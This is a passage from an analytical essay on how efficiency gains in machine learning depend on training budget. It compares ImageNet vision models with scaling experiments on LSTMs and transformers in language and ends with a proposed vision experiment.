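A slope in data also can't be used as a slope in compute, because networks differ in how many operations they use per image. Zhai and colleagues found that a tiny ViT had to see nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to do equally well in a test with ten labelled examples per category, and about 20 times as many to do equally well after full fine-tuning. ViT-L/16 uses 49 times as many operations per image, so it needed about half as much compute as the tiny network in the first test and about two and a half times as much in the second.

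More recent work on image-text models suggests a gain that grows with the training budget. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. Its fitted curves include an error floor and an allowance for random guessing, so the exponents alone don't show which model scales better, and the study instead compares how steeply the curves fall at chosen budgets. Without any fine-tuning, MaMMUT's error on ImageNet falls faster than CLIP's. This result concerns a change in what the models learn to do, though, not a change from convolution to attention.

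*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) lists 620 training runs of AlexNet, ResNets, EfficientNets, ViTs, ConvNeXts (convolutional networks with features taken from transformers) and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. None of the runs used more than 1.4 million images, so they can't extend the comparison of network designs to large budgets. For larger scales, the study uses 12 existing ConvNeXts and ViTs, which other groups had trained on different datasets and with different objectives.

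## A direct test of scale dependence in language models

The ImageNet estimates don't show how an efficiency gain changes as the training budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured this directly, though in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In a November 2025 paper, since revised, they trained old and new networks at many budgets and compared the resulting curves.

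### The networks and their budgets

The old network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for text before 2017. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. The new network was a transformer, which uses attention to relate each token directly to earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by replacing four components of the new one with older versions.

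The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10^17. Both used less compute than AlexNet's training run.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned each kind of network separately. At a series of sizes, they tried eight learning rates on short runs, then fitted a rule that predicts the best rate from the network's size. They scored the networks by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the loss above that level.

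### Small gains since 2017

Before the scaling runs, they measured individual improvements on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and calculated how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
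| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter | Stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05 |

The retro transformer reverses four of these changes at once and keeps AdamW. If the separate effects multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves give a gain of only 1.33 times. Individual training curves give 2.7 times, so the measured gain is uncertain by a factor of two. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate effects multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain is 7.9 times.

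Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a network suit each other, so that an old part does more harm in a modern network than in its original one. For the same reason, the 14-fold gain on ImageNet that Ioffe and Szegedy reported for batch normalisation and several accompanying changes may not multiply with gains from later architectures.

### A gain that grows with the budget

The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over it by about 7. The same increase in the retro transformer's budget multiplies the modern one's advantage by only about 1.3. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. The changes since 2017 therefore look close to scale-invariant, although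 the difference of 0.004 between the two transformers' exponents would still multiply the advantage by 1.8 over six orders of magnitude.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM depends heavily on where one measures it:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Budgets of 2017 | about 77 |
| Budgets of 2023 | 352 |

Only the first row is well within the measured range. The LSTM's fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run, and the last two rows require extrapolating much further.

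The gain from 2017 to 2023 grows more slowly than the exponents imply. This is apparently because the 2023 figure assumes transformers sized by a rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, which put most of any extra compute into a bigger network. In 2022 researchers found that network size and training data should grow equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from this correction mathematically, taking the 2022 equation for loss as true. Their formula gives:

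| Budget under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

A gain can therefore shrink and then grow as the training budget increases. Someone who measured only at 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would conclude that the correction had stopped helping, although it matters most at the largest budgets. A straight line through two ImageNet measurements could mislead in the same way.

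Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2012 to 2023 also includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They take that figure from other studies. The latest version gives a total of 3,360-fold. The first version gave 6,930-fold, as does the abstract they submitted to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. With either total, most of the gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale, and the total is well below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for the same period.

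### The choice of reference

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except that each has a larger budget than the last. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year in the first version of the paper, even though nothing new is discovered after the first model. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain is always a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero.

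Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, applies this to historical estimates. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets. Measuring against LSTMs would then show another tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, even if nobody had improved an algorithm. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

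A reader of his post doubted that this explains the published estimate for language models. The dataset behind that estimate contains many models from after 2018, trained with a range of amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should in principle find no progress. But the reader also noted that compute and time rise together in the data, which makes the results very noisy. The nine-month estimate for vision has the same weakness.

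The 44-fold figure is less exposed to this problem. Hernandez and Brown kept the target at AlexNet's accuracy, which also kept AlexNet's budget fixed, so growing budgets can't have inflated the gain. The problem returns when someone applies the gain to the largest training runs, because the baseline is then AlexNet at a budget nobody has trained it with.

Using the first version's curves, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if training budgets grow as they did historically, but only 155-fold if the budget stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing budgets and every 13 months with a fixed one. Even the slower rate is misleading as a forecast, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

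### Objections to the extrapolation

Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, responded in a post for Epoch AI. He largely accepts that gains in language models depend on scale, and that estimates like his overlooked this. But he thinks the experiments are too small to be conclusive, because their results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale might change over that range.

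The revised paper tests how sensitive the total is to the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents. Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% smaller or larger, a change of less than 0.007. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they didn't fix the loss at any measured budget, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second test is unreasonably harsh, because it also changes the predictions for runs they had already carried out. The first test is fair, and it casts more doubt on any particular total than on the conclusion that the gain grows.

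The LSTM's tuning could matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. In their tests, a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer version at every size, and turning off the dropout used in the original recipe lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

The LSTM may still have been held back because it learned from errors over stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use the full 128-token passage. But longer passages might favour the transformer even more, since *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the transformer's steeper improvement with size to its use of long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an earlier study of speech models that found a steeper slope for transformers,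 so the direction of their result has some independent support. In vision, however, most of the transformer's apparent advantage disappeared when researchers compared it with a better convolutional network.

The list of scale-invariant improvements may also need revision. Forethought cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts networks, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates disagree, but in both studies the gain grows with the budget. The gain from removing low-quality text from the training data may instead shrink as the budget grows. Forethought cites a study in which this filtering helped at small budgets but hurt performance with enough compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* describes constant-factor improvements as more common than ones that change the exponent, though it presents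 two changes of its own that steepen the curve.

Another reader of Byrnes's post listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a version of the Muon optimiser. Gundlach replied that these fall outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023. That is a good answer for the historical total, but it leaves open whether newer improvements depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, partly because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Data quality may be their most important omission. Ho thinks better training data could account for most of the progress in language models. He points out that capabilities improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute. Gains that need larger budgets can't easily explain that improvement. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2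 for a 600th of the cost. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and faster software making up the rest.

Published benchmark scores don't resolve these disagreements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability and assumes that better algorithms raise it equally at every budget. If the gains depended on scale, the slope of capability against compute would differ between algorithms. The study had enough data to estimate this slope for only three model families, with four models in each. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with the lowest for the newest family. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the newest family's algorithms would lose their advantage as budgets grow, but four models per family are far too few to support that conclusion.

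### Whether research follows the available compute

Even if past gains grew with scale, future ones might not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple models of how AI capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training compute T. The usual one is

C = A × T

Here, doubling A always doubles capability. They then consider an extreme alternative:

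C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, and raising it further has no effect until compute grows. If compute stayed fixed, capability could not exceed T².

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, which seems too strong given the size of the experiments. More interesting is their suggestion that researchers may have developed methods that favour large budgets because budgets were growing. Without the prospect of large runs, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. If compute stayed limited for a long time, they might focus on getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past pace of progress at a fixed budget could then understate what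 a determined effort would achieve.

Others stress how hard it is to find good methods without large experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A response to Josephson argues that careful researchers could in principle use small runs to predict a large gain at scale, even when the small runs show little or no benefit. How well this works depends on how regular the scaling curves are, and the Chinchilla correction shows that they can be irregular.

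This objection applies to finding methods for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers might look for methods that suit small runs, which take little compute to test.

ImageNet offers some evidence that research can adapt to a limit on compute, since MobileNet and ShuffleNet were designed to work within the limits of phones and achieved large savings in compute. But a few years of progress can't show how long such savings would continue.

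The argument is also a reason not to assume that the language result holds for the 44-fold figure. If methods tend to suit the budgets their designers had in mind, language research would have produced gains that grow with scale, while research on small image classifiers would have produced gains that are largest at small sizes. EfficientNet's shrinking lead over ResNets fits this, although its designers' choice of very large images probably explains much of the decline.

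### What carries over to ImageNet

An efficiency gain can depend on the budget in either field, but the size and direction of the language result are much less transferable.

The two fields look quite different at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small language models progressed far more slowly than people had assumed, with a 7.9-fold gain at the easy target. On ImageNet, the gain at AlexNet's budget was 44-fold in only seven years, so slow progress on small models is evidently not a general rule.

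It is also unclear which language comparison the step from AlexNet to EfficientNet resembles. Both are convolutional networks, so the step could resemble the one from the retro to the modern transformer, where the gain barely changed with scale. But AlexNet lacks the residual connections and batch normalisation that let later networks become much deeper, so it could be more like the LSTM and fall further behind as budgets grow. Vision transformers don't settle this, because researchers compared them with ResNets, not AlexNet.

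The language models also had plenty of text for every size of network, whereas a scaled-up AlexNet might be limited by the size of ImageNet-1k. Its gain curve would then reflect the size of the dataset as much as the quality of the method.

### An equivalent experiment in vision

To run a direct test on ImageNet, researchers would train AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet and a more recent network at a series of budgets from about 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. They would choose each budget in advance, which avoids the selection bias in published results. At each budget they would try several network sizes and keep the best, since a network that is too large or too small for the budget makes its method look inefficient.

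Researchers would need to decide what counts as scaling up AlexNet. Widening its layers and adding more of them, with ordinary tuning, would stay close to Hernandez and Brown's definition. Adding batch normalisation or residual connections would not, so those belong in separate runs. Testing these additions alone and together, at both a small and a large training budget, would show whether their gains multiply.

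Fair tuning would take much of the effort. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* sets a good precedent by fitting a separate training recipe for each architecture. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* refits its curves for image-text models with a constant learning rate to check that the comparison doesn't depend on the schedule.

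The experiment should use two datasets. Training on ImageNet-1k would answer the question as Hernandez and Brown posed it, and training on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images would show what happens when data is less of a limit. The researchers would evaluate all the networks on the same ImageNet test and calculate the gain only at accuracies that both the old and new methods reached. They could fit the curves without the largest runs and check how well the curves predict those runs.

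Existing runs can't replace this experiment. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* lists 30 AlexNet runs on different numbers of images, but they all use the same network size. Its compute figures for AlexNet come to about 1.4 billion operations per training image, the amount needed for one forward pass. They evidently leave out the backward pass and repeated epochs, so anyone reusing the runs would have to recalculate their training budgets.

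At a third of its peak speed, one H100 chip would finish a run of 10^20 FLOP in about three and a half days. The final language experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older chip. Tuning would multiply the total compute for vision, but a university group could plausibly afford it. A run of 10^21 FLOP would take ten times as long and probably need a much larger collection of labelled images.

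Suppose the gain is 44-fold at AlexNet's budget. If it grew as steeply as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, it would be about 190-fold at 10^20 FLOP. With a slope of −0.1, similar to the rough estimate between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, it would fall to 26-fold over the same range. The experiment should easily distinguish the steep rise from a constant gain. The gentle decline would be harder to detect, because a 5% error in one of the curves can change the estimated gain by a factor of 1.6, nearly as much as the fall from 44 to 26.
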